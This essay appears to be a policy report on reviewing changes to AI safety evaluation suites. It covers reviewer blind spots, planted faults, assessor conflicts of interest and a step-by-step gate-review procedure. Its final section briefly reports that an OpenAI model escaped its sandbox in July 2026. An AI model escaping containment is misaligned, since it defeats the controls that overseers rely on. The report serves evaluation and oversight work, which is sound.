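Tentative evidence from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is less encouraging. OpenAI kept 500 problems after three engineers had judged each one, but about 82 of them later proved faulty. Even if all 1,199 rejected problems were faulty, at least 6.4% of the faulty problems got past all three engineers. If one engineer's objection was enough to reject a problem and the engineers' misses were unrelated, each engineer must have missed at least 40% of the faulty problems. So the engineers either often missed faults individually or tended to miss the same ones, but the totals don't show which.

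Published outside reviews don't answer this question either, because they include only the problems someone found. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss, for example, don't show how many problems OpenAI and METR both missed.

### Planting known faults

A company can measure $\rho$ by planting faults in a copy of its suite and seeing who finds them. It might change some correct answers in the key, make a grader reject a correct answer because of its format, or remove a tool that a task requires. Its own reviewer and an outsider would then review the same copy without talking to each other. The person who planted the faults would keep the list and not take part in the review.

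Suppose the company plants 40 faults. Each reviewer finds 28 and misses 12, and eight of the misses are the same. Two unrelated reviewers with these miss rates would both miss three or four. The estimated correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{8/40 - 0.3\times 0.3}{0.3\times 0.7} \approx 0.52.$$

With only 40 faults, the true value could easily be from about 0.25 to 0.7. The company could narrow this range by combining results from several reviews, provided the reviewers and the types of fault were similar.

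Zubeldia and colleagues offer a useful design. For most papers, they planted 12 errors, covering four types at three levels of severity, and spread them over three copies so that no copy had an unnatural number. They also gave the reviewers a copy with no planted errors and counted false alarms. Counting false alarms matters because a reviewer who calls every item faulty will find every planted error but waste the time of everyone who has to check the claims.

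Reviewers may also find planted faults by following accidental clues. Zietsman (2026) put one bug into each of several short programs and asked AI models to review them. One program contained an unused line of code that hinted at the answer. One model found the bug in all five attempts with that line present, but in only two after Zietsman removed it. In another case, a model read the files containing the correct specification before it answered. A company should therefore have someone who doesn't know the answers look for such clues before the review, and keep the list of faults where no reviewer or AI tool can open it.

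A harder problem is that people can plant only the faults they can imagine. If the whole field believes that models don't recognise a certain kind of test, nobody will plant an item whose fault is that models do recognise it. The measured correlation may then be too low, because it leaves out the blind spots that everyone shares, including the person who wrote the list of faults. Taking faults from past incidents would help, since the people who wrote the original tests failed to imagine them. The company could also plant an omission by deleting all the scenarios about one danger and seeing whether either reviewer notices.

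### Comparing two lists

It is cheaper to let two people review the real suite separately and compare their lists. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 faults, reviewer B finds 15, and ten are on both lists. B found half of A's faults. If B is equally good at finding the others, B's 15 are about half of all the faults, so the suite has about 30. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of shared faults. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some of them and then catching a second sample.

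The two reviewers have found 25 different faults, and an estimated five remain. This estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated. If both tend to notice the same obvious faults, B will find a larger share of the faults A found than of those A missed, and the estimate will be too low. The same two lists could come from a suite with 50 faults, in which case 25 would remain and the correlation between the reviewers' misses would be only about 0.36. A large overlap could therefore mean either that the reviewers have found nearly all the faults or that they tend to notice the same ones.

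The estimate can also be too high. If a virologist checks the answers and an engineer checks the graders, their lists may not overlap at all, and the formula would give an infinite number of faults. The comparison makes sense only for parts of the suite that both reviewers examined and were qualified to judge. False alarms can raise the estimate too. If four of the faults that only A reported turn out to be sound items, the estimate falls from 30 to 24.

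Somebody also has to decide when two reviewers have found the same fault. One might write that a grader is too strict, and the other that it rejects answers with two decimal places. The company should decide which findings match before it calculates the total, since a few matches could change the result a lot.

Because of these limits, comparing the reviewers' lists is most useful as a warning. If two careful reviewers each find many faults but few of the same ones, the suite probably has many more, and the company should keep looking before it relies on the result. An estimate that few faults remain deserves much less trust, unless a test with planted faults has already shown that the two reviewers tend to miss different things.

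### Similar experts or different ones?

An obvious objection to seeking dissimilar reviewers is that experts often agree because they have learned the same true things. Replacing one of two virologists with a poet would make their judgments less correlated, but the review would be worse. The AI evidence supports part of this objection. In the study of planted errors, two small models trained for reviewing or for detecting errors found less than 3% of the errors, so they could add almost nothing to a review even if their blind spots were unusual.

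Shared instructions can also help reviewers find more errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues told one AI model which four kinds of error to look for, its detection rate on the astrophysics papers rose from 36.7% to 52.5%. The share of its points that were false alarms also rose, from 1.0% to 19.3%. A common checklist for human reviewers might have similar benefits and drawbacks, and would probably make them less likely to look for anything that wasn't on it.

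The formula implies that a reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the developer's can be much less thorough than a similar expert and still be equally useful as an addition to the developer's own review, though not as a replacement for it. Suppose the developer misses 20% of faults. An outsider with a similar background also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, so 12% of faults get past both. A reviewer whose misses were unrelated could miss as many as 60% and leave the same 12%. But if that reviewer missed 80%, 16% would get past both, and the company would have been better off with the similar expert.

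Nobody knows how strongly outside reviewers' errors correlate with the developer's, so a company can't calculate which reviewers would be best. It can still look for people who learned the subject outside AI evaluation. For a test of hacking skills, that might be an engineer who defends hospital networks. It can also give two similar experts different tasks, with one reading transcripts while the other rebuilds the grader from its written description. Skilled reviewers will sometimes disagree about what they find, but it matters more here that at least one of them notices the fault.

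Even reviewers who differ in many ways may all miss the same hard fault. In Zietsman's experiment, one program broke the medical coding rule that a code for how an injury happened, such as a fall, can't be the patient's main diagnosis. Four AI reviewers from three model families had five attempts each, and none found the error. The test was small and its bugs were chosen to be difficult, but a fifth general-purpose model might well have missed the error too.

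An automatic test based on the written rule caught the error immediately, though its author wrote it to catch that particular bug. A suite can still include similar checks that don't depend on a reviewer's attention. Before using a new grader, staff could run it on answers they know to be correct, written in several formats. This would probably have exposed the fault in the CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12". Somebody still has to know which rules and formats to check. For the medical program, a hospital's coding clerk was more likely to know them than another software reviewer.

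## Who should choose and pay the reviewers?

AI developers choose most of the outsiders who review their tests, and often offer to pay them. A hospital coding clerk who spots an error in a medical program, for example, will find it harder to report it plainly if she hopes the program's developer will hire her again. The best evidence that such arrangements can distort reviews comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors filed far fewer false reports once factories no longer chose or paid them.

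### Bias without dishonesty

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. That rules out paying for a favorable report, but an assessor may still want another contract. Suppose an assessor earns $500,000 for a review and expects a 90% chance of another contract at the same fee after a mild report, but only 60% after a harsh one. The harsh report lowers its expected income by $150,000, even though the developer pays the full fee for the current review either way. An assessor who could fairly call a weak test either "limited" or "unreliable" may therefore choose "limited".

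Other rewards can have the same effect. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) mentions assessors who used to work for an AI company and still own shares they can't sell, and assessors who later take jobs at companies they reviewed. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found such incentives push findings towards what managers want. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, but the prospect of a sale that large could matter more to an assessor than any fee.

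A developer can also get a favourable review by choosing a lenient assessor. Suppose five honest assessors differ in how strictly they count failures. For a model with a true failure rate of 6%, their results vary around 6% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the five results will average about 4.8%, below a 5% limit. A developer that knows from earlier reports which assessor is the most lenient can often get its model through the gate without pressuring anyone.

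A tight schedule can stop an assessor from finding a fault it would have reported. Before OpenAI released Astra, SecureBio agreed to a review of five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the schedule. AEF-1, a standard several assessors have voluntarily adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

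The developer may then want a say in what the assessor publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded assessors. OpenAI replied that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that assessors it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work and establish a working relationship with it. Both companies have trade secrets to protect. But under Anthropic's rule, a new assessor may feel it has to get along with the company to earn the freedom to publish, which gives it a reason to soften its first reports.

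Pressure to please the developer is a separate problem from missing the same faults the developer misses. A reviewer paid by a charity can still share all the developer's blind spots, and a reviewer from an unrelated field can see a fault and play it down to keep a client. Planting faults in a suite can test what a reviewer notices, but not what the same reviewer would write about a real fault a week before a launch.

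### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many factories that could pollute heavily to have a private firm audit them each year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

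They randomly chose about half the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Factories in the new system no longer picked their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then visited the factories to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

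The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports can't have come mainly from a lack of skill.

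Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest reports presumably made it riskier to keep breaking the limit.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A central pool might have achieved little if nobody had checked the readings.

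### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that skilled people can report the same kind of facts differently depending on who hires them. The effect on the factories may also carry over, because a developer that expects a frank review has more reason to fix a weak grader before the reviewer arrives.

But a chimney's emissions have a true value that a second engineer can measure. A second person can check a disputed answer key or grader in much the same way, but no second check can establish that a failure is "low-severity" or that 8% is a better limit than 5%.

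Paying reviewers of AI evaluations for accuracy could backfire if accuracy were judged by agreement with a second reviewer. Reviewers would earn more by repeating what most people in the field believe, and a reviewer who noticed something new would lose money unless she could prove it. A reviewer pool could safely pay for accuracy on planted faults and checkable facts, and pay a flat fee for judgement.

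Gujarat also had a legal pollution limit and a regulator that could punish factories for breaking it, whereas AI developers mostly write their own limits. Gujarat's old audits were also so bad that reform could improve them a lot. Nobody has shown that AI assessors falsify results, so a similar reform might improve their reports much less.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how a developer's money can damage trust in a test even when there is no sign that it changed a score. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning this. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

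Epoch AI said in January 2025 that its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying for them, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept to this.

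Epoch AI's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, it might have learned the answers to the others. The check can detect only a large difference, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems would typically score from about 13% to 37% on a set of 50.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This shows that Epoch AI was willing to publish a result that was awkward for its funder. It doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power.

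Epoch AI's listed projects also include a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and model evaluations for xAI in 2025. Having several clients makes an organisation less dependent on any one developer, though not on developers as a group.

Late disclosure would be a serious problem if a release depended on the test. Before seeing any scores, a reviewer judging a switch from an old benchmark to a new one should know who paid for the new one, who owns it and who has seen the answers.

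### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

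According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but believes the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet. Waiting for one could have meant years without an embedded assessor, so Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with its own money.

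Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to defend. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its report could hurt sales at Accenture, its parent company. Koivula and Tlaie describe a similar conflict at Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

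Accenture's size gives it some protection, because it could survive losing the evaluation contract, whereas a small non-profit might have to dismiss most of its staff. The contract is not exclusive, so Accenture can assess other developers and Anthropic can add other assessors, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. But NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. The companies could start by disclosing whether anyone at Faculty earns a bonus that depends on Accenture's income from Claude.

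On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded assessors to be "meaningfully independent". By October, it had more than 200 signatures, according to Reuters. The letter sets three minimum conditions. An assessor should not belong to or be governed by a frontier AI company, should have no other significant commercial business with one, and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The letter also calls for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings.

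These minimum conditions still allow a developer to pay its assessor a fixed fee. That is probably realistic while other funding is so scarce, but it leaves the assessor worrying about the next contract.

### METR's refusal of company money

METR, which relies on donations, has a stricter rule. It tells donors that it can't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies or money given at their direction. Beth Barnes, its founder, has written that METR had never taken payment from these companies for running evaluations. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

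METR still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and it has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. It wrote its report on the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another non-profit. The two organisations told Reuters that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this risk had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their account shows that unpaid assessors can feel some of the same pressure as paid ones.

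Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address links to investors or friendships. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

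METR's record doesn't show whether its reviews are biased. It has objected to important parts of Anthropic's evidence while agreeing that the risk was very low. A biased reviewer might have reached that verdict, but so might an unbiased one if the risk really was very low. A second review by people with no ties to either organisation would be better evidence than further disclosures, though such people may be hard to find.

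### Who else could pay?

| Who pays | Can the developer cut off the money after a harsh report? | Who else could influence the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, by not renewing the contract | The developer's business partners |
| An industry pool | Not alone | The largest contributors |
| Philanthropy | No | Donors |
| Government | Not directly | Politicians and officials |

Industry pools have a long history. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, which grew into the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie offer it as a model for AI. By their account, the association also insured the boilers. This may matter a great deal, because the association would presumably have lost money if it passed a faulty boiler, so it had a reason to be strict. An AI pool that only paid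 for reviews would lack that incentive. Developers might also agree to keep reviews lenient, or leave the pool after a harsh one unless a law or contract bound them to stay.

Philanthropic funding makes a reviewer more independent of developers. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as money the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they treat free credits from a model's provider as giving only partial control. However, a reviewer who will need another grant may write what donors like to read. A donor who fears AI could reward alarming findings, and one who owns shares in an AI company could reward reassuring ones. Donations may also be too small or irregular to fund reviews of every important gate change at every large developer.

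A government can raise far more money and keep paying after an unpopular finding, but it may not want to. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A president with that view might cut the budget of an agency whose reviewers kept finding faults, and a president hostile to one company might ask the reviewers to examine that company more closely.

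A compulsory levy would combine some of these advantages. If developers had to pay 0.1% of their annual revenue into a public fund, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would contribute $10 million a year whatever the reviewers found. Politicians could still abolish the levy, but they would have to change the law.

No payment system removes the temptation for reviewers to take a later job at a company they reviewed. Barnes writes that METR competes with AI companies for staff, and government salaries would make recruitment even harder. Requiring reviewers to wait two years before taking such a job would reduce the temptation but also discourage some of the best people from becoming reviewers.

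### Who should choose?

Developers know what skills a change requires, which is the one good argument for letting them choose their own reviewers. But they could describe those skills and let someone else choose the reviewer.

Choosing assessors by lot prevents a developer from picking the most lenient one. In the example with a true failure rate of 6%, a randomly chosen assessor would report 6% on average. If strictness follows a normal distribution, about one in six would still report a rate below the 5% limit. Averaging the results of two randomly chosen assessors would reduce that chance to about one in 12.

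A lottery needs enough qualified entrants. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Only some of them could review a test of virology or hacking skills. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A strict ban on past ties could leave nobody eligible for the lottery.

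Measures to protect trade secrets could make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that the companies and assessors have discussed preventing staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Developers reasonably fear that these people could carry secrets to a rival. But a ban would make each team more dependent on a single company and leave fewer people available for a draw.

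A regulator could match reviewers to the work better than a lottery could, and it wouldn't need the developer's consent. But it could become too close to the industry, especially if its officials relied on developers for information or hoped to work for them. A biased regulator could do more damage than one biased developer, because it would choose everyone's reviewers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight of AI. Publishing the list of qualified assessors and choosing from it at random would limit the regulator's power, although officials would still decide who was on the list.

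A developer can give its reviewers more independence without waiting for a law. It could pay three years of fees in advance to an organisation it doesn't control, and let that organisation choose an assessor for a single three-year term. The assessor would then have no renewal to lose. The developer would have to explain its systems to a new team every three years, though overlapping terms would help. As in Gujarat, someone else should recheck a random sample of the factual findings.

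## How could a review before a gate change work, step by step?

Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for reviewing a gate change. Published proposals cover parts of the job, such as planning a test, choosing outside assessors or reporting what they found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the field of AI auditing "developing but still immature", so even these parts have had little testing. A developer could combine them into nine steps:

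1. Classify the change.
2. Write down the reason for it before seeing how it affects the new model's result.
3. Run the old and new suites on the same models.
4. Choose reviewers who suit the change.
5. Collect their views separately, then let them discuss.
6. Answer each recommendation in writing.
7. Name the person who decides.
8. Publish the change and any dissent.
9. Set a date to look again.

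Most of the steps come from published sources, but the order, the classes of change and the rules for emergencies are new proposals. No developer has reported trying the whole sequence.

### Before anyone sees the new score

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 public benchmarks against 46 good practices. It advises maintainers to release a new version of the task after a minor update, such as removing faulty prompts, and a new version of the whole benchmark after a major one. This helps researchers know which scores they can compare.

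It is better to classify a change to an evaluation suite by how it could affect a release decision than by its size. In the invented example with 200 scenarios, the developer dropped 20 as faulty, and the model's failure rate fell from 7% to 2.8%, below the 5% limit. Removing faulty prompts would count as a minor update, but here it allowed the model to pass the release gate.

| Effect of the change | Example | Review |
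|---|---|---|
| No saved result changes | Fixing a spelling mistake in a comment | An entry in the log |
| Some results change because of an error anyone can check | Correcting a wrong date in the answer key | One qualified person outside the launch team |
| The suite's coverage, the pass mark or the consequence of failing changes | Dropping all scenarios about one danger | Full review |
| A model that failed now passes | Dropping 20 scenarios | Full review, whatever the reason |

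The person who wants the change shouldn't choose its class. Staff could also avoid a full review by dropping 20 scenarios one at a time, so the developer should add up the changes since the last full review before classifying the next one.

The proposer then writes down the reason. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators submit their goals, test design and planned analysis to a time-stamped store before they collect data. Evaluators may depart from the plan if their final report explains how and why. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers also register their decision criteria before deciding on deployment.

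The person proposing a gate change has often seen the results already, because people usually notice a faulty scenario when a model fails it. To reduce the bias this can cause, the developer's staff can write a general rule for what makes a scenario faulty, such as "it leaves out a fact that a safe answer needs". Someone who hasn't seen any results then applies the rule to all 200 scenarios in random order, so the scenarios the model passed get the same attention as those it failed.

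A developer can prove when it wrote the rule without revealing a secret test. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and gives the hash to an outsider. Later, the outsider can check that the file produces the same code. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing office-style work, uses hashes to freeze a set of held-back tasks. A hash doesn't show what staff knew when they wrote the file. Staff could also register five rules and later reveal the most convenient one, so the outsider should count the hashes it receives.

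### Old and new suites side by side

Next, the developer runs both suites on the new model and on some others, which should include one already in public use and one the developer knows to be unsafe. Suppose the 200 scenarios test a chatbot that advises tenants on housing benefit. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the two comparison models.

| Model | Old suite (200 scenarios) | Developer's revision (180 scenarios) |
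|---|---|---|
| New model | 14 failures (7.0%) | 5 failures (2.8%) |
| Model in public use | 9 failures (4.5%) | 7 failures (3.9%) |
| Model known to be unsafe | 40 failures (20.0%) | 35 failures (19.4%) |

The unsafe model still fails the revised suite, so the suite still has some use. But the revision removes nine of the new model's failures and only two of the public model's, which makes the new model look safer than the public one.

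This doesn't prove that staff were biased, because a better model can fail a faulty scenario that a worse one passes. For example, the new chatbot's answers may reflect a recent change in the law that the answer key omits. Reviewers have to read the scenarios to find out, and the comparison gives them nine to start with.

Both columns should use the same saved answers. The 180 shared scenarios then contribute the same failures to each column, and any difference comes from the 20 that staff removed. Running the model again might change some answers by chance. Separate repeated runs can measure that variation, but 14 of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined came with neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty.

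Saved answers also let staff review a new grader quickly, because they can grade the old answers again without running the model. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) uses this approach for systems that make predictions, and its audit of saved predictions takes seconds on an ordinary processor. A change to the prompts or tools takes longer to check because the model has to do the tasks again, and some agent tasks take hours.

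Staff need a rule for when to allow a repeat run, because otherwise a developer could repeat the new suite until the model did well. *ClawProBench* would allow a repeat only if the testing software or the model's provider failed. If a developer adjusts its system after a low score and tries again, the new result gets a different label.

### Choosing reviewers and hearing them separately

Reviewers should have the skills the change calls for. A methodology review takes knowledge of the subject and of test design, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Few people have both, so a developer will often need at least two reviewers. The Forum adds that a review of documents can't catch errors that appear only when the tests run. A new grader therefore needs a reviewer who will run it as well as one who will read its instructions.

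For the housing-benefit scenarios, the developer might choose two benefits advisers and an engineer from outside the launch team. If it wanted to raise the 5% limit instead, the panel would need to include tenants.

Reviewers should form their own views before they hear anyone else's. In the *BetterBench* study, at least two of the researchers scored each benchmark independently and then had to agree on a final score. A third could decide if they failed to agree, but they always reached agreement. That may mean the criteria were clear, or that one person usually gave way, so a developer should keep the separate scores as well as the agreed one.

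The Delphi method makes it harder for a confident or senior person to sway the others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it with 272 experts. In September 2025, they rated AI risks and could give reasons for their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw how everyone had rated each risk and read the reasons without names, and could then change their own ratings. A panel of three or five people could complete two rounds in a few days.

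For some questions, the study counted ratings as consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. On a panel of five, all five ratings would have to be within one point and at least four would have to be the same. One strong objection would therefore prevent consensus, which is useful if the objector is the only one who has noticed a serious fault. The panel should then look into the objection instead of pressing the objector to change their rating.

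### What the reviewers find in the 200-scenario suite

The three reviewers receive the 20 scenarios that the developer dropped, mixed in random order with 40 that it kept. They don't know which scenarios the developer dropped or how any model performed on them. Mixing the scenarios stops the reviewers from assuming that every one is faulty.

The reviewers find that 12 of the 20 dropped scenarios were faulty. The new model had failed four of those 12. The other eight were sound, and it had failed five of them. The reviewers find nothing wrong with the 40 that the developer kept. Restoring the eight sound scenarios gives 10 failures in 188, or 5.3%, so the model still does not pass the gate.

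Twelve of the scenarios the developer dropped were faulty, but the other eight were good, and that was enough to change the decision. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the whole change would have had to either keep the faulty scenarios or lose the good ones.

The result is also very close to the limit. If the reviewers had found one more of the failures to be faulty, the model would have passed, with nine failures in 187, or 4.8%. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors often repeat only the results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, so this result qualifies for a repeat.

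The main problem is that the suite is too small, and repeating the run won't solve that. With 10 failures in 188, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 2.9% to 9.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that independent evaluators should judge whether a test has enough statistical power, meaning enough cases to detect the failure rate that matters. The table shows how often two models would get the wrong result, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of real situations.

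| True failure rate | Wrong result | Chance with 188 scenarios | Chance with 2,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Model fails | 22% | 1% |
| 6% | Model passes | 30% | 3% |

Writing another 1,800 good scenarios would be expensive, so the developer may decide to write only a few hundred. But it should choose the number before it runs the model again. If it added scenarios in small batches and stopped as soon as the failure rate fell below 5%, the model would be more likely to pass by chance. Replacing the suite each time the model fails it would have the same effect. A model with a true failure rate of 6% has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one of three fresh suites of 188 scenarios.

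### Answering, deciding and publishing

The reviewers in the example recommend restoring the eight sound scenarios and enlarging the suite. The developer should accept each recommendation, reject it with a reason, or postpone it to a stated date. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when it published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations about gpt-oss. If the developer answers in writing and promises, for example, 300 new scenarios by March, the next reviewers can check in April whether it added them.

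One named person then decides whether the changed suite takes effect, and the record lists the objections that person read.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for the published account. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The 20 reports on leading AI models examined in the paper usually explained what the evaluators tested and how, but most left out important context. Only three gave details of how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people who provided human scores for comparison. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources.

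An entry for a gate change can be short and doesn't have to reveal what the scenarios contain. The developer could write that it removed 12 of 200 scenarios as faulty, that reviewers rejected eight other removals, and that the new model's result went from 14 failures in 200 to 10 in 188. It could add that the release remained blocked and that one adviser would have kept two of the 12. The suite also needs a new version number, which should appear beside every score. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* recommends versioning the evaluation code and recording the settings, prompts and scoring methods.

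A developer should also say when the result will stop being valid. None of the 20 reports did so. Staufer and colleagues suggest triggers such as substantial further training, new components in the system or a new use. For the housing chatbot, a change in benefit law would be another trigger, because it could make correct answers wrong. A fixed expiry date is still useful, since people may not notice a trigger.

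### Reviewing secret tests

Publishing a test can ruin it, because its questions may end up in the data that developers use to train their next models. Test authors can mark their files with a unique string of characters so that developers can filter them out, but *BetterBench* notes that test authors can't force developers to do so. Some tests also contain information that could help people cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports from a meeting of government AI institutes that what evaluators should share "remains an open question".

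A reviewer can sometimes read only the items that the developer wants to change and a random sample of the rest. The reviewer, not the developer, draws the sample. If 20 of 200 items are faulty, a random sample of 30 has about a 97% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only two are faulty, the chance is about 28%. Sampling therefore catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. In the housing example, finding 40 sound scenarios doesn't rule out 11 faulty ones among the 140 that nobody read.

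If an evaluation contains dangerous material, the developer can divide the review. A cleared specialist reads the questions in a secure room, while an engineer tests the grader on harmless questions with the same format. Without learning anything about weapons, the engineer can check, for example, whether the grader rejects a correct answer because it has an extra decimal place.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists protections that other industries already use. Companies let auditors read documents in supervised rooms, give them accounts that switch off automatically, and log which files they open. These measures take staff time, and AI developers may have few people experienced in running them.

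Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Limited access to the model's internals | Substantial | A large improvement in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

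The levels are more specific than the existing rules. The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess what the evaluator is studying. Neither specifies exactly when an evaluator needs access to a model's internals.

The access levels are better suited to testing models than to reviewing tests. Somebody checking the 20 dropped scenarios needs the scenarios, the chatbot's answers, the grader's reasons and the pass mark, but almost no access to the model. A developer that offered only AL1 would withhold most of what this reviewer needs, while one that offered AL3 would give unnecessary access to the model. The METR review of gpt-oss had this problem, because METR saw transcripts and training details but not the thresholds. It would be better to agree on access to the model and access to the test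 records separately.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that an independent body also keep a set of questions hidden from the developer. Comparing a model's scores on the hidden questions with its scores on questions the developer has seen can reveal leaks, as with the holdout problems in FrontierMath. But testing a model on the developer's servers sends the hidden questions to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them. Technical solutions such as secure enclaves, which process data without exposing it, could also help, but Charnock and colleagues doubt that these are efficient enough for large-scale use yet.

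Regularly replacing some questions limits the damage from leaks, but each replacement is also a small gate change, because the new questions may be easier. The developer can check for this by keeping some old questions in each new version. If a model's overall score rises but its score on the old questions doesn't, the new questions are probably easier. If the developer is replacing questions because of leaks, it should keep the ones most likely to still be secret.

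### Tighten now, loosen later

After an incident, a developer may need to change a gate the same day. When OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox in July 2026, for example, waiting two weeks for permission to test for escapes would have been unreasonable. A sensible rule would let developers tighten a gate immediately but require a review before they loosen one, since tightening a gate by mistake usually does less harm than loosening it by mistake.

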